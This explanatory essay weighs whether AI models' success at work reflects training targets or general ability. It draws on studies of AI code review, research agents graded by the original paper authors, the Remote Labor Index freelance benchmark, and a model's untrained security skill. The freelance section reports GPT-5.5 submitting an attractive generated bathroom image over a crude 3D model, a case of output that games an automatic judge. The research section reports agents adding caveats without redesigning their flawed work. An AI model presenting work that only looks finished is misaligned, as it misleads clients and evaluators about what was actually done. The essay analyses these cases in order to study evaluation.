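Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

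The fall from 180% to 30% could mean that models are good at the step developers trained them for and bad at the steps that follow, but it could also occur if models were excellent at every step and a company still required people to approve each release. At the company He and colleagues studied, models did take over some of the later work. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewing code is closely related to writing it, though, so this is at best evidence that models' skills transfer between similar tasks.

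Heavy training on code also doesn't guarantee that a model will help programmers. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. Models had already been trained extensively on code by then, so the training target alone was a poor guide to how useful they would be.

### Research without an automatic check

AI research includes both programming and work that is much harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote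 the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6 and rejected both. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. One agent tested a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

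Kirgis and colleagues contrast this with research tasks that have an automatic score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, on which agents have beaten human experts. The contrast fits the training-target account well, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs automatic scores. But open-ended research is also harder for people. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask other researchers to attempt them in six days.

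Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the agents' failure, though. Both used less than half of their budget for model calls. One planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Their own AI reviewers never recommended accepting the papers and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. As with the car-wash question, the models had the relevant information but didn't act on it.

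If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward, making research judgement another training target. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right. The results are also preliminary, because there were only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

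### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a test covering a much wider range of paid work. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and include 3D models, floor plans, animations and web applications. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours to complete a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

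The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give the top rate as 16.1%.

The rise is only partly due to better models. The newer agents also had a better harness, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the others.

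Models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that can be quick for a professional but is still beyond the models. Yet the models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The training-target account can explain part of this pattern, since there is far more suitable training data for coding than for playtesting. But the agents operate graphical software by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot, which would seriously handicap even a player who understood a fast game perfectly.

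The test also shows why training models for such work might be hard. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 17.9% and 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A developer who used this judge to train models would partly be rewarding work that only looked finished.

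Even a high automation rate would leave much of a freelancer's job untested, because the projects exclude work such as direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that tests of this kind consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so success wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs.

### Broad gains and abilities that developers didn't target

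Some evidence from workplace tasks favours the general-ability account. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. The study used more than 6,000 tasks based on the U.S. Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers.

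Developers are unlikely to have trained models separately for each of those thousands of tasks, so some of the improvement probably came from transfer. But a language model could address all of the tasks in text, and pretraining covers such tasks broadly. Developers' work on many skills at once could also explain broad gains, as it could explain correlated benchmark scores. Such gains don't conflict with the uneven freelance results, because a model can improve at every task and still be much better at some than at others.

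An ability that developers hadn't trained for at all would be more direct evidence. The best-known recent candidate is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at computer security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, and attributes the skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The claim of strong ability doesn't depend on Anthropic's own tests, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement over earlier models on multi-step simulations.

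If this account of the training is right, the model's skill at security is a commercially important case of transfer, and it is hard to explain on the strict view that a model can do only what its training rewarded. However, finding a security flaw is a lot like finding any other bug. In both cases the model has to read code, work out what the code will do with unusual input and test the idea. Practice at programming would therefore help with security even if it did nothing for music transcription or errands. Pretraining text presumably also contained many discussions of security flaws, so a lack of dedicated training doesn't mean that the subject was new to the model.

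The timing doesn't show how general the ability is either. Anthropic (2026) reports in its system card that the model scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, which could mean that a more general ability improved. But the AI Security Institute notes that models had already been improving quickly at security tasks. To measure the transfer, Anthropic would have to train two copies of a model, one with the extra coding practice and one without, and compare them on security tasks and on work unrelated to code.

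### Why results at work can't settle the cause

A model can do badly at a job even if it has the necessary ability. It may lack information that everyone in the office knows, such as which customer always pays late. A new employee would also lack this information at first, but could ask colleagues and remember their answers. A model usually loses such answers after each task unless its harness saves them. Sutskever thinks people rely on continual learning, so he would count this as a limit on a model's generality. A company could still reduce the problem by keeping better notes, without training the model further.

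Organisations also take time to change. In He and colleagues' study, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and twice its earlier level after nine. The developers may have learned to use the tools better, or the tools may have improved. He and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking for jumps in output after new models came out. They found an equally large effect for an invented release date in a month with no new model, so the method couldn't isolate the effect of better models.

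Checking an agent's output can take longer than producing it. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and an agent does it correctly 70% of the time. If checking takes 40 minutes and a person has to redo the failures, each task takes 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58 minutes of human time on average. If checking takes five minutes, the total falls to 23. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but it saves two minutes per task in the first and 37 in the second.

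These causes often occur alongside a lack of training, so their effects are hard to separate. Programming has plenty of training data and quick automatic checks, and much of the information a model needs is in the files. Planning an office move has little of all three. Suppose a model's success rate equals its skill multiplied by the share of the necessary information it receives. A success rate of 27% could then mean a skill of 0.3 with 90% of the information, or a skill of 0.9 with 30% of it. The first case would fit the training-target account and the second would fit the general-ability account, but a company's records would show the same success rate in both.

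People also choose whether and where to use AI. In He and colleagues' study, the developers who adopted it early were already much more productive than the others. Companies tend to use models for work the models already do well, and AI developers have a commercial reason to train models further on whatever companies use them for. A strong link between training and success at work would therefore not show which caused the other.

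Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned access to GPT-4, which let them measure whether it helped. But everyone with access had the same model, so the experiment couldn't show how different training would have changed the results. Testing that would require two versions of a model that differed only in their training on one kind of work, each tested with and without full information. If the version with less training did almost as well as the other once it had full information, its original weakness would have come mainly from missing information. If it still did much worse, the lack of training would be the better explanation.
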